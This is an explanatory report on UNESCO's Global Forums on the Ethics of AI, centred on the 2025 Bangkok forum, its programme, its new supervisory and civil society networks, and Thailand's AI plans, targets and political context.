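# The 2025 UNESCO Global Forum on the Ethics of AI in Bangkok

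## The Recommendation and the forums from Prague to Riyadh

The third UNESCO Global Forum on the Ethics of AI met in Bangkok from 24 to 27 June 2025, at the Centara Grand hotel and convention centre at CentralWorld. UNESCO is the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, and the Global Forum is its recurring meeting on how countries should govern artificial intelligence. Ministers, civil servants, regulators, academics, companies and civil society groups attend. The theme in Bangkok was "Ethical Governance of AI in Motion". According to The Story Thailand's *Thailand to host first UNESCO AI Ethics Forum in 2025*, the forum was the first in the Asia-Pacific region, and its hosts were UNESCO and three Thai ministries (digital economy and society; higher education, science, research and innovation; education). The hosts expected a little over 800 people. ACN Newswire's *GFEAI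 2025 Concludes Successfully* (2025) reports that more than 1,000 came, and the Thai government's *H.E. Prime Minister Paetongtarn Positions Thailand as Regional Leader in Ethical AI* (2025) reports that they came from 104 countries.

UNESCO convenes the forum to promote a single text, its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (the Recommendation). UNESCO's notice for Bangkok, *The 3rd Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the event as a platform for getting all its member states to carry out the Recommendation.

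### The Recommendation

UNESCO's General Conference, in which every member state has one vote, adopted the Recommendation in November 2021. The text runs to about 50 pages, according to *The path to AI is our helpful and welcome assistant* (2024) on GOV.SI, the Slovenian government's website. It begins with four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just societies. Ten principles follow, including proportionality, safety, fairness, privacy, human oversight, transparency and accountability. The text then sets out what governments should do in eleven policy areas, such as data, gender, culture, education, health and the economy. For example, governments should keep AI out of social scoring and mass surveillance, should not hand over life-and-death decisions to AI systems, and should include a gender action plan in their national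 digital policies.

The Recommendation sets out what states "should" do. Under UNESCO's constitution, a convention needs a two-thirds majority in the General Conference and binds the states that ratify it, while a recommendation needs only a simple majority and is not ratified. Member states must still put the text before their competent authorities within a year and report from time to time on what they have done. But no court hears complaints under the Recommendation, and a government that builds a social scoring system does not break international law merely by departing from it. UNESCO has stressed that this recommendation, unlike other international instruments, came with chapters on monitoring and evaluation and with tools for putting it into practice. That is a real difference in design, though each government still decides whether to use the tools.

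The Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), one of those tools, comes up at every forum. It is a questionnaire and consultation process for finding gaps in a country's laws, institutions and skills for ethical AI, and it ends in a country report with advice on what to fix. An agency that buys or builds a single AI system uses a second tool, the Ethical Impact Assessment, to check that system against the Recommendation's principles.

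Sources disagree on whether 193 or 194 states adopted the Recommendation. The correct figure is 193, which was UNESCO's membership in November 2021, after the United States and Israel had left at the end of 2018. The United States rejoined in July 2023, bringing the membership to 194, the number given in UNESCO's *AI Ethics*, its press release from the 2024 forum. In the summary of a late-2024 workshop in Digital Watch's *WS #45 Fostering EthicsByDesign w DataGovernance & Multistakeholder*, the UNESCO official Rosanna Fanni applies the later figure to the adoption, speaking of a standard agreed by 194 member states. Inria Chile, the Chilean arm of a French public computing institute, gives the right number but writes that the 193 states "signed" the document, although states do not sign UNESCO recommendations. In July 2025 the United States announced that it would leave again at the end of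 2026.

### Prague and Kranj

The first Global Forum was held on 13 December 2022 in the Czernin Palace in Prague. The Czech Republic, which then held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union, hosted it under UNESCO's patronage. The programme consisted of two ministerial sessions and expert roundtables on gender bias, transparency, the environment and the private sector, according to the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Czernin Palace hosted the Global Forum*. Jan Lipavský, the Czech foreign minister, called the Recommendation "an effective instrument". This was an early judgement, since the text was a year old and UNESCO was only then showing governments how to apply it.

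These tools were the main announcement. Digitalna koalicija's *First Global Forum on Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* records that the forum presented both the RAM and the Ethical Impact Assessment as new. At a roundtable on the Ethical Impact Assessment, Nayat Sánchez-Pi, who runs Inria Chile, argued that developers should assess ethics throughout the machine learning cycle instead of adding a separate check at the end. She wanted the assessment tools included in widely used open-source libraries such as scikit-learn, because many of their users are not specialists and would benefit most from built-in limits.

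After Prague, UNESCO piloted the two tools and worked on an online observatory of AI ethics. Both projects were on the agenda of the second forum, which Slovenia's Ministry of Digital Transformation hosted on 5 and 6 February 2024 at the Brdo Congress Centre outside Kranj. (Some listings, including Digital Watch's *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI 2025*, give the location as Ljubljana, the nearby capital.) The first morning was devoted to the RAM, and representatives of fifteen countries, from Senegal, Jamaica and Vietnam to Estonia and the United States, described their governments' progress. GOV.SI reported that around 50 countries were already taking part and that another 150 would join in the near future. The second number cannot be right, since the two add up to more than UNESCO's membership. In the afternoon UNESCO presented the observatory, a joint project with the Alan Turing Institute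 in London and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency. It was to collect the country assessments and examples of good practice.

The headlines went to the companies. On 6 February, according to STA's *Major tech companies commit to UNESCO framework for ethical AI* (2024), eight of them signed an agreement with UNESCO. GOV.SI's *Slovenia hosts the Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) names the eight as Microsoft, Mastercard, Lenovo, GSMA (strictly a trade association of mobile operators), INNIT, LG, Salesforce and Telefonica. They undertook to:

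- carry out due diligence so that their AI meets safety standards;
- identify harmful effects, and prevent, mitigate or remedy them in line with domestic law;
- treat testing before a system's release as essential, and develop risk assessments for systems already on the market.

The agreement was a letter of commitment, and UNESCO overstated its force by writing that it "compels" the companies to play their full part in guaranteeing human rights. UNESCO cannot inspect or fine companies, and the Recommendation behind the letter does not bind even the governments that adopted it. Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI did not sign. An account by LG AI Research, the Korean group's AI laboratory, gives a clearer idea of what the signatories gained. It reported that the firms on the corporate panel all tied AI ethics to their customers' trust. LG also joined UNESCO's Business Council for Ethics of AI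 in Kranj. Microsoft and Telefonica chair the council, and its members help design and apply the Ethical Impact Assessment.

A less conspicuous panel mattered more for Bangkok. It covered how public authorities supervise AI in practice, according to UNESCO's report (Publicnow, 2024). One of the moderators, Huub Janssen of the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure, chaired a working group in which European authorities shared their experience of supervising AI. Supervision was pressing in Europe because the EU's AI Act, then a few months from adoption, would oblige every member state to appoint supervisors. UNESCO brought European regulators together with the experts leading RAM exercises in Brazil, Chile, Morocco, Senegal and southern and eastern Africa. There was reason to doubt that governments yet knew how to supervise AI. In 2023, the World Privacy Forum, a research group, reviewed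 18 AI governance tools that governments used and found that 38% included faulty or ineffective ways of measuring AI systems. The panellists agreed unanimously that authorities needed networks to share experience. In a session afterwards, the partners in a project on AI supervision explained standards, audits and impact assessments to participants.

LG AI Research noticed that countries such as Morocco, Somalia, Jamaica and Oman worried about missing out because they lacked data, infrastructure and trained people. Delegates from the United States, Britain, western Europe and East Asia talked more about managing risk. The Americans and British proposed cooperating through what LG calls an AI safety lab, presumably the AI safety institutes that both governments had announced the previous November. China's delegates said that rich and poor countries are in different situations and that global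 rules must allow for this.

### Bangkok and Riyadh

Sixteen months later, in Bangkok, UNESCO launched the supervisors' network as the Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities (GNAIS). An official of Luxembourg's data protection regulator, the CNPD (2025), attended its closed session on 24 June 2025, where members discussed priorities and the benefits of joining. A second network, for civil society organisations and academics, also had a forerunner in Kranj, where the last panel discussed civil society's part in governing AI and in the country assessments. Fanni had mentioned the plan for this network at her 2024 workshop. Thailand announced an AI Governance Practice Center for the region. UNESCO framed the Bangkok meeting around the RAM and what more than 60 countries had learned from it.

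Riyadh therefore inherited two networks little more than a year old. Saudi Arabia co-hosted the fourth forum from 15 to 17 September 2026 through its Data and AI Authority and the International Center for AI Research and Ethics (ICAIRE), a Riyadh institute under UNESCO's auspices. Some notices, such as DevelopmentAid's *The 4th Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, give 14 September as the start date. Albasrawi's *UNESCO’s Ethics of AI forum opens in Riyadh* (2026) reported that the forum "opened" at a press conference that day, but the official opening ceremony was on 15 September. Albasrawi also noted that no Arab country had hosted before. Saudi interest in the forum was not new. *Humanity 5.0 without neglect is our biggest and most difficult challenge* (2024), from Slovenia's Ministry of Digital Transformation, lists Abdullah Alghamdi, the president of the Data and AI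 Authority, among the officials whom the Slovenian minister met privately in Kranj.

Xinhua's *بدء أعمال منتدى اليونسكو العالمي لأخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي في الرياض* (2026) reports that Alghamdi listed Saudi Arabia's domestic measures in his opening speech. They were a 2021 data protection law, a 2022 set of AI ethics principles in line with the Recommendation, and, from 2026, a national framework for managing AI risk and a scheme of AI ethics labels. Reports of the first day mention nothing on the scale of the Kranj agreement or the Bangkok networks.

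The agenda had also changed. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union, told the opening session that people were increasingly worried about the safety of AI and oversight of its growing capabilities. He also raised data centres' use of energy and water, and the future of jobs. Åsa Regnér, UNESCO's deputy director-general, tied the forum to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which had met in July. She wanted the Riyadh forum to turn the shared vision of that meeting into practical steps, 吴 and 罗 report in *全球人工智能伦理论坛探讨伦理原则落地实施* (2026). Research also linked two of the host countries, Slovenia and Saudi Arabia. In *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI (GFEAI) 2026* (2026), the Slovenian AI centre IRCAI invited papers for a workshop it was running in Riyadh with UNESCO and ICAIRE, five years after the Recommendation's adoption.

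### Four forums compared

| Forum | Theme | Attendance | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prague, December 2022 | Ensuring inclusion in the AI world | 13 governments named | Digitalna koalicija; Inria Chile |
| Kranj, February 2024 | Changing the Landscape of AI Governance | over 600 people, nearly 70 countries | LG AI Research; GOV.SI |
| Bangkok, June 2025 | Ethical Governance of AI in Motion | over 1,000 people, more than 100 countries | The Story Thailand; ACN Newswire |
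| Riyadh, September 2026 | Improving global cooperation for the ethical governance of AI (from the Chinese) | 1,200 people | 吴 and 罗; Xinhua |

Hosts or organisers supplied most of the attendance figures, which do not always match those from other sources. LG AI Research put attendance at Kranj at a little over 500 people from 67 countries. By either count, the forum grew much more between Kranj and Bangkok than between Bangkok and Riyadh. The 194 member states that 吴 and 罗 mention for Riyadh are the number invited, not the number that attended.

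Two members of the European Union hosted the first two forums, and the series then moved to Southeast Asia and the Gulf. The mix of participating countries changed before the venues did. Of the thirteen governments that Inria Chile names as present in Prague, eight were European and none was African. At the second forum, in Kranj, LG AI Research found that an overwhelming majority of the countries were developing ones.

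Speakers' hopes for international rules seem to have changed with who was attending. In Prague, Gabriela Ramos, then the UNESCO official in charge of AI ethics, spoke of a "real convergence" between the agency's efforts and the EU's to build strong regulation around the world. Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) reports that Alghamdi argued there that countries should share common principles but fit their policies to their own priorities and cultures. His position is close to what China's delegates had said in Kranj, and governments can agree on it more easily because it requires less of each of them.

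Talk of putting the Recommendation into practice hardly changed after 2022. LG AI Research heard "execution" stressed repeatedly in Kranj, UNESCO advertised Bangkok as a move "from principle to action", and Alghamdi called in Riyadh for turning "shared principles into action". Practical support grew with each forum, at least through Bangkok: tools in 2022, the first national experience with them in 2024, and networks of people to use them in 2025. The number of countries using the RAM rose more slowly, from around 50 in February 2024 to "over 60" by the end of that year. UNESCO still gave the figure as "over 60" when it announced the Bangkok forum.

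## UNESCO's aims and what the Bangkok programme did

UNESCO held the Bangkok forum to help its member states turn the Recommendation's principles into national policy. According to ASPBAE, an Asia-Pacific adult education association whose secretary-general attended, the official objectives were for countries to share what they had learned from building AI policies and institutions, for ministers to hear about concrete solutions, and for UNESCO to help governments with inclusion, innovation and skills.

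In her opening speech on 25 June, Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's director-general, said AI could raise crop yields in Thailand and help its doctors with complex diagnoses, as quoted in The Reporter Asia's *UNESCO Taps Thailand to Host Global Summit Shaping AI Ethics*. But she said it could also widen the gap between people with the skills to benefit from it and everyone else. She called this a global problem that needed international cooperation, and described UNESCO's mission as "to prepare the world for AI and to prepare AI for the world".

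She then listed what UNESCO had done so far. The Nation's *UNESCO chief praises Thailand as cultural hub embracing ethical AI balance* (2025) gives the main items: the business council, a leading role in the G20's working group on AI, training for more than 8,000 judges and legal professionals, and readiness assessments in more than 70 countries. Most of these are activities rather than results. She came closest to describing a result when she claimed that the Recommendation had influenced ASEAN's guidelines on AI governance and inspired the African Union's AI strategy, but neither of those documents binds governments either.

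Irakli Khodeli, who heads UNESCO's Ethics of AI Unit, said in an interview on 26 June that the forum "is not a talk shop" but a workshop where members could "exchange notes". He acknowledged that members wanted different things, with some governments stressing security and others access to AI. His remarks appear in The Star's *UN agency pushes AI ethics standards as US-China tech rivalry deepens* (2025), a South China Morning Post report from a UNESCO-sponsored trip. In September 2026, Åsa Regnér told the Riyadh forum that governance still "struggles to keep pace" with AI, Xinhua reported.

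### The programme, day by day

Globethics (2025), a Geneva-based ethics organisation, reports that it held a side event with Chulalongkorn University and other partners on 23 June, the day before the forum opened. The event was about ethical AI in a time of global insecurity. A linked event on 24 June dealt with who benefits from AI and who is left out. BRIDGES, a research coalition connected to UNESCO, published one outcome statement for both days.

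The forum proper began on 24 June, the day of the supervisors' closed session. Members of UNESCO's expert groups also took part that day, including Caitlin Corrigan, executive director of the IEAI, an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich. She belongs to both Women 4 Ethical AI and AI Ethics Experts Without Borders. The advance programme listed ministerial sessions on AI governance and regional cooperation. About 35 ministers came, mainly from Asia-Pacific, Africa and Latin America.

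Azoulay and Thailand's prime minister, Paetongtarn Shinawatra, led the public opening on Wednesday 25 June. Jaron Lanier, an American computer scientist known for his early work on virtual reality, gave a keynote that day, recorded in the video *The 3rd UNESCO Global Forum on the Ethics of AI* (2025). Maki Katsuno-Hayashikawa, the director of UNESCO's Jakarta office, moderated a plenary on the RAM, in keeping with the day's theme of national policy. UNESCO launched its two networks on 26 June, and the forum closed on 27 June.

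The organisers ran 22 thematic sessions and 11 side events over these days, according to IRCAI's *12 Best Papers Recognized for Advancing Ethical AI* (2025). The subjects included education, health, disability, courts, disaster risk, neurotechnology and quantum computing. With so many subjects in so few days, most can have had little more than an introduction.

David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute spoke in a session on technology, policy and innovation. He wanted developers to replace the Silicon Valley motto "move fast and break things" with "move fast and save things". According to ASPBAE, he meant that developers should still build quickly but attend to ethics as they build, instead of fixing the damage later. Other speakers in the session warned that AI designed to seem human misleads people and makes its developers less accountable, and they wanted communities to benefit from the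 use of their data.

Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, said in a panel discussion reported by The Star that countries can easily agree on a word such as transparency but have much more trouble turning it into practical measures. UNESCO had been struggling with this problem since 2021.

Corrigan, who sat on a panel of women leaders on the final day, took three needs from the discussion: data on the gender gap in AI, not just in science and engineering as a whole; funding for gender equality policies; and more attention to AI harms that fall mainly on women. Without the data, nobody can tell whether the gender action plans that the Recommendation asks for are working.

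The day before the forum, Twentytwo13's *AI ethics takes centre stage as Bangkok hosts global forum starting tomorrow* listed three speakers from the event website: Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister; Kao Kim Hourn, secretary-general of ASEAN; and Doreen Bogdan-Martin, head of the International Telecommunication Union. It is less clear whether these three attended. Neither The Star nor ASPBAE mentions any of them, but neither outlet set out to list every speaker.

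### How many people came

UNESCO reported over 1,200 participants from 88 countries. ASPBAE, IRCAI and Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Launches Networks to Advance Ethical Artificial Intelligence, Public Participation* give the same figures. The Star and ACN Newswire reported more than 1,000 people, which is compatible with UNESCO's figure. The accounts conflict on the number of countries. The Thai government gave 104, and Pattaya Mail's report of the opening, *Thailand hosts 3rd UNESCO Global Forum on AI Ethics at Centara Grand*, gave "over 104". Thai officials may have counted registrations while UNESCO counted attendees.

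Seven months later, IRCAI's *UNESCO publishes official proceedings from the Global Forum* (2026) reported more than 2,700 participants from 90 countries. This total may include an online audience, since it has more than twice as many people as the earlier figure but only two more countries. For attendance in Bangkok, the earlier figure of 1,200 people from 88 countries is safer because UNESCO and its partners gave it within weeks of the event.

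### The research workshop

UNESCO and IRCAI also issued an open call for research with two tracks, one for law, public policy, ethics and the social sciences and the other for technical work. They selected 36 papers and offered to subsidise the authors' travel, according to IRCAI's *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI (GFEAI) 2025*. Twelve papers received awards: three joint first prizes, three second, three third and three honourable mentions.

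Nancy Kwangwa, a librarian at the Women's University in Africa, in Zimbabwe, shared first prize for a study of AI literacy training at her university. The course taught students and academics how AI works and how to use it without plagiarising or depending on it too much. She found that people used generative AI more responsibly and openly when staff and students learned about its risks together. She recommended that universities make such training part of the curriculum.

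Shi Hao Lee and Supheakmungkol Sarin shared second prize for a paper on an online observatory that tracks AI policy in eleven Southeast Asian countries. AI Safety Asia, the group behind the observatory, held six roundtables with more than 1,000 participants in all, conducted over 30 interviews and tested three versions between September 2024 and March 2025. The project was probably among the most practical of the winners for officials in the region, who had no single place to compare their neighbours' rules.

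Several other winners also wrote about programmes they ran. An official at Egypt's communications ministry described Egypt's mix of laws and voluntary codes, and a Brazilian team described Brazil's AI observatory. One of the Brazilian paper's co-authors, João Pita Costa, is a researcher at IRCAI, which organised the call. Such papers are useful to a government that wants to borrow an idea, but they are weak evidence that the idea works. The proceedings, which UNESCO published in January 2026, contain only the 36 abstracts, so readers cannot check much.

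### How the RAM works

The RAM is UNESCO's main answer to the difficulty that Zeng described. It divides "readiness" into five dimensions. ANTARA's *Indonesia shares AI RAM insights at UNESCO global forum* reports that Nezar Patria, Indonesia's deputy minister of communication and digital affairs, named them at the plenary as legal, social, scientific, economic and technological.

A country starts with a questionnaire that covers all five. One question, which The Star quotes, is whether there is "a specific consideration for the impact of AI on land and water use". If a government trying to attract data centres, which can use a great deal of water for cooling, has to answer no, it has found a gap. In the consultations that follow, a water authority or a farmers' association could explain how much the gap matters in that country. Patria valued this stage in Indonesia because it gave those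 involved a shared understanding of one another's needs and expectations.

The country report then sets out the strengths and weaknesses identified during the process and ends with recommendations. In the imagined case, one non-binding recommendation might be that the government include a limit on water use in its permits for data centres.

A weakness of the method is that a "yes" on the questionnaire shows that a policy exists, but not that anyone enforces it. Governments also supply the answers about themselves, so the reliability of the results depends heavily on whether the consultations include people willing to contradict them.

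Gabon was one of the first African countries to carry out the assessment, in 2024. Since then, the government has set up a national technical committee on AI and used the recommendations to structure a national strategy, according to SUFE's *Strengthening AI Governance in Africa* (2026), an article on a Shanghai university's website. This is modest progress for two years, as the strategy was still in development in spring 2026.

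Azoulay's total of more than 70 countries, up from the "over 60" in UNESCO's notice for the forum, includes countries that were still carrying out the assessment, among them seven of the ten ASEAN members. Azoulay expected Thailand, one of the seven, to present its preliminary results in Bangkok.

### The network of supervisory authorities

A government that follows such advice and appoints an AI supervisor soon finds that few people have done the job before. GNAIS grew out of a European project that addressed this lack of experience. UNESCO, the European Commission and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure launched the project, "Supervising AI by Competent Authorities", in The Hague on 5 October 2023, according to the Dutch Authority's *Designing Institutional Frameworks for the Ethical Governance of AI in the Netherlands* (2023). The Commission paid for it through a fund that supports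 administrative reform, and the partners used it to help authorities prepare for the EU's AI Act.

On 28 May 2025, a month before the Bangkok forum, the partners gathered supervisors and researchers at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris. Huub Janssen, the Dutch official who had moderated in Kranj, chaired a session on how to organise and fund authorities of different sizes, according to the programme, UNESCO's *Capacity Building for Competent Authorities on AI* (2025). UNESCO published the papers in November as *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* (2025). Its editors credit two existing networks, one European and one Nordic-Baltic, with helping authorities prepare faster, and they present GNAIS as building on the same insight.

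Kevin Zandermann of the Tony Blair Institute, one of the contributors, explains why AI supervisors cannot simply copy aviation supervisors. Aviation safety rests on the assumption that engineers can fully specify a system and trace the cause of a failure. An AI system's behaviour emerges from its training data and can change with new data or a new setting. Zandermann therefore wants authorities to monitor systems in use, keep libraries of past failures and their remedies, and share early warnings across borders. A new authority could begin by putting someone in charge of oversight and starting a structured file of cases. His argument is particularly good support for a network, since a small country's regulator will see few failures of its own to learn from.

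GNAIS offers something close to the simpler end of this plan. Members exchange experience and have access to training and a repository of case studies, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz. SUFE lists the members as AI regulators and bodies responsible for data protection, cybersecurity, digital governance and innovation oversight. The network has no enforcement powers, so a member that learns of a dangerous system from a colleague abroad can act against it only under its own country's law.

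Azoulay said the network would help governments develop "effective and coherent" rules. The Reporter Asia went further and predicted lighter burdens for companies that operate in several countries. That would require many governments to change their laws in the same direction, and exchanging case studies is at best a first step.

So far GNAIS has spent much of its time getting organised. Its members met privately on 24 June, two days before the official launch. At what Okaz calls its first meeting, in Paris, members reviewed the terms of reference, proposed work plans and training materials, and heard a Dutch proposal for subgroups. Saudi Arabia's Data and AI Authority joined around the same time, which Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Joins UNESCO Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities* also reports. In January 2026 Luxembourg's data protection commission announced that it had been elected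 co-chair alongside the Saudi authority (CNPD, 2026). The Saudi authority was therefore co-chair eight months before it co-hosted the Riyadh forum.

Recruitment in Africa has been slower, and nine months after the launch a large part of the continent was still outside a network described as global. UNESCO held an information session in Libreville, Gabon's capital, on 31 March 2026, with ministries, regulators, researchers and civil society groups. Stéphane Nze-Nguema, of UNESCO's office there, said Gabon would be the first French-speaking African country to join if it did.

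### The civil society and academic network

UNESCO launched the second network, the Global CSO and Academic Network on AI Ethics and Policy, at a plenary on 26 June. Globethics (2025), a founding member, reports that the session introduced an initial work plan and invited other organisations to take part. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins UNESCO's Global CSO and Academic Network on AI Ethics* lists the network's aims as strengthening the position of civil society and universities in AI governance, helping them work with each other and with UNESCO, and sustaining that cooperation on the basis of human rights.

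Fadi Daou, the executive director of Globethics, told the plenary that debates about AI are really about power. His organisation was then surveying civil society and university networks, and its early results pointed to three obstacles to taking part: too little technical expertise, too little awareness of the opportunities, and too little money. Daou thought these kept groups out more than political resistance did. Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, said many groups had lost funding since the Trump administration shut down the American aid agency USAID.

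A twelve-person coordination group leads the network. Its members include Jamila Venturini of the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales, Anita Gurumurthy of IT for Change in India, Saida Belouali of Mohammed Premier University in Morocco and Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute. The group covers several regions, though three of the twelve work for French organisations. A UNESCO official, Achim Rosemann, coordinates the network, and UNESCO's ethics team wrote to Media Rights Agenda in July 2025 to say that it had been admitted.

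The network's first subgroup followed in October 2025, when UNESCO presented the network at a Globethics conference in Geneva. Globethics chairs the subgroup, which is to train and mobilise organisations, especially from poorer regions, to help make AI policy. Globethics (2025) said it was designing a course to help civil society groups use AI and join debates about it. A course can help with the first two obstacles in the survey, but groups that have lost their funding will still need money to pay their staff.

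## Why Thailand hosted the forum and what followed at home

Thailand's government saw the forum as a way to make Bangkok the place where other countries in the region would learn to govern AI. The Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), part of the digital ministry, could already do some of the teaching, as it had run an AI governance centre since 2022. In late 2024 Sak Segkhoonthod, a senior adviser at ETDA, said that Thailand wanted to set up a training centre with UNESCO for the region's developing countries (Bangkok Post, 2024).

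### Stated and inferred motives

On 4 December 2024 (UNESCO, 2024), the three host ministries and UNESCO announced their partnership at a launch event in Bangkok. Bangkok Post's *Ministers pledge to make Thailand an AI learning hub* gives the ministers' reasons. Prasert Jantararuangtong, the digital minister, said the forum would build trust in AI governance and help make Thailand a "learning hub" for it. The higher education ministry wanted 30,000 more AI engineers within three years and 100 AI innovations worth 40 billion baht.

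Before the forum, Prasert also said that Thailand was ready to be a leader in AI ethics and not merely a host. He was quoted in a Thai National Security Council press release, *Thailand, Led by DPM Prasert, to Showcase Leadership*, which also promised delegates World Heritage sites and Thai art. Officials hoped this display of "soft power" would bring money to local areas, so tourism was also a stated motive.

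ETDA ran a public festival, Bangkok AI Week, alongside the forum from 23 to 27 June. At the festival's opening, Sak outlined the government's plan for an AI economy, according to The Reporter Asia's *Thailand unveils "Smart User" AI strategy, eyeing 500 billion baht investment* (2025). Thailand would adapt open-source models from abroad for farming, medicine, tourism and government services, and would build its own models only for the Thai language. It would not compete with companies like Nvidia in making chips. Hosting an ethics forum suited this strategy, because a country that plans to rely on AI made elsewhere has good reason to learn how to check it.

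The Reporter Asia inferred a further motive in *Thailand Proposes Regional AI Governance Hub at UNESCO Forum* (2025). It argued that a reputation for ethical governance would attract foreign investment, skilled workers and research institutes, because responsible companies would prefer to work in Thailand. Officials did want investment, but this argument was the outlet's own, and it gave no example of a company that had chosen a country because of such a reputation.

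The idea that hosting let Thailand avoid siding with the United States or China is also an inference. Boston Consulting Group's *AI Infrastructure* lists "geopolitical neutrality" among the country's attractions, since Thailand can deal with AI companies from both powers. But the consultancy was writing about data centres, and Prasert did not mention neutrality when he explained the bid. A later digital minister came closer to the idea in July 2026, when he or she offered Thailand as a "trusted convener" between regions. Thailand had little chance to act as one at the Bangkok forum, because neither power sent an official delegation.

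### Paetongtarn's speech and the US$15.4 billion

Prime Minister Paetongtarn Shinawatra set out three aims in her opening speech on 25 June, according to The Nation's *Thailand unveils AI ethics centre, pledges major investment at UNESCO forum* (2025). The first was to spread the benefits of AI, for example by helping farmers manage water and doctors diagnose disease earlier. The second was to guard against misuse, especially deepfakes and misinformation, through clear rules, better tools for checking content and wider digital literacy. The third was for AI to support workers instead of replacing them, which would mean retraining many of them.

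She then listed the National AI Committee's targets. Thailand would have 10 million AI users, 90,000 AI professionals and 50,000 AI developers. More than US$15.4 billion would go into infrastructure, and another US$61 million into an open-source AI platform and a national data centre.

Prasert had already announced the same training targets, with a two-year deadline, after Paetongtarn chaired a meeting of the committee on 1 May. He had also said that he expected at least 500 billion baht (about US$15.4 billion) of investment. According to the Thai Public Relations Department's *Government Aims to Develop Thailand into AI Regional Hub* (2025), the money was to come from public and private sources in Thailand and abroad.

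By the time of the forum, some official accounts were describing this expected investment as government spending. Thailand's National Security Council (2025) wrote in a post about the opening ceremony that the government "has allocated" the US$15.4 billion. This is almost certainly wrong, because Tortermvasana and Leesa-nguansuk (2025), in *Thailand to invest $15.4bn into AI*, described a plan to promote investment by "all stakeholders". Sak also said during the same week that he expected private companies to spend about 500 billion baht on Thai data centres in 2026 and 2027.

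The government's contribution became clearer in August, when the National AI Committee approved 25 billion baht (about US$770 million) for the 2026 and 2027 fiscal years, according to w.media's *Thailand approves US$770 million to drive AI adoption* (2025). That is 5% of the figure in the speech. The rest was mainly a forecast of company spending. The forecast was plausible, since BCG reports that investors applied to build US$23 billion worth of data centres in Thailand in 2025, though not every application leads to construction.

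The Thai government also set a target of at least 4 billion baht (about US$120 million) in economic value from AI initiatives by 2027. This is less than 1% of the US$15.4 billion infrastructure figure, which is what all investors together might spend on data centres, cloud services and computing. The ratio is a poor measure of whether that investment is worthwhile, because the target covers only the benefit the government expected from AI initiatives within about two years, and data centres will earn money long after 2027.

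The target for economic value is uncertain. Sak gave a figure of 2 billion baht for 2026 and 2027, mostly from higher productivity and quality in business. Paetongtarn gave US$150 million, or nearly 5 billion baht, in her speech, and the higher education ministry had hoped for 40 billion baht from its 100 innovations alone. None of these figures came with a method of calculation, so it will be hard to show that the government has missed its target.

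During the forum, ETDA, the state computing institute NECTEC and the non-profit data.org agreed to train 10,000 AI and data professionals, ACN Newswire reported. The Stock Exchange of Thailand's *Rebooting Thailand's Future* (2026) reported that the country had around 20,000 such professionals and needed 100,000, but that their number was growing by only 1.4% a year. At that rate, Thailand will not come close to the target of 90,000 in 2027.

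### A change of government

Paetongtarn was in serious political trouble when she gave the speech. A week earlier, on 18 June, a recording had leaked of her phone call with Hun Sen, Cambodia's former prime minister, about a border dispute between the two countries. In it she called him "uncle" and criticised a Thai army commander. The Bhumjaithai party, the second largest in her coalition, left the government the same day, and she had to reshuffle her cabinet.

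At the forum, Prasert said the expected reshuffle would not interrupt the AI plans, The Nation reported. *Quote คำพูด "รองนายกรัฐมนตรี" Press Conference* (2025), an official summary of his press conference from Thailand's National Security Council, promised continuity "beyond political transitions". The Constitutional Court suspended Paetongtarn on 1 July, four days after the forum closed, and removed her on 29 August for breaching ethical standards. Anutin Charnvirakul, the leader of Bhumjaithai, became prime minister in September.

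The promise has held up fairly well. Prasert chaired the August meeting that approved the 25 billion baht, while Paetongtarn was suspended. Anutin's digital minister, Chaichanok Chidchob, then took up the goal of making Thailand a regional centre. In July 2026 he told the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance about the Bangkok forum, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Thailand's statement at the High-level Governmental Plenary* (2026). He also offered Thailand as an "AI Governance Sandbox", where governments, companies, academics and civil society groups could test rules together. Later that month he told a Huawei conference in Bangkok that he wanted Thailand to become a hub for "trusted AI", according to Xinhua's *Thailand urges global tech partners to help build "trusted AI" hub* (2026).

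It probably helped that the same officials stayed involved. Chaichana Mitrpant headed ETDA at the time of the forum and still did a year later. Rojana Lamlert, who led the agency's AI governance team in 2024, was its director in 2026.

### The AI Governance Practice Center

Their main project was the AI Governance Practice Center (AIGPC), which built on Sak's idea of a regional training centre. Prasert proposed it on 24 June 2025 at a ministerial session that he chaired with Lidia Brito of UNESCO. Ministers and officials from more than 20 countries attended. He said the centre would help governments exchange policies, train officials and developers, and promote ethical AI technology.

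Paetongtarn announced the centre in her speech the next day. She and Azoulay also agreed to make it a UNESCO "regional partner" for carrying out the Recommendation in Asia and the Pacific. The Thai government called this an "official launch", but no new centre opened. *Thailand Steps Up Cooperation with UNESCO Advancing Its Role on Global Stage* (2026), from Thailand's Public Relations Department, says Thailand was still "preparing to establish" the centre on 15 May 2026, when Anutin met Azoulay's successor, Khaled El-Enany. A month later, in Thailand4's *ETDA to Host AI Governance Week 2026* (2026), ETDA still referred to the centre's "planned establishment".

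ETDA relaunched the project at AI Governance Week, which it held in Bangkok from 29 June to 3 July 2026. It called the first day the "AIGPC Annual Conference", although the centre barely existed. Pattaya Mail's *Thailand expands AI governance efforts with week-long national forum* (2026) reported that the agency's existing governance centre would become the AIGPC that week. The new centre is therefore largely the old one with a new name and a wider role. It is meant to offer tools, training and advice to organisations in Thailand and to help neighbouring countries develop approaches that fit their own laws and institutions.

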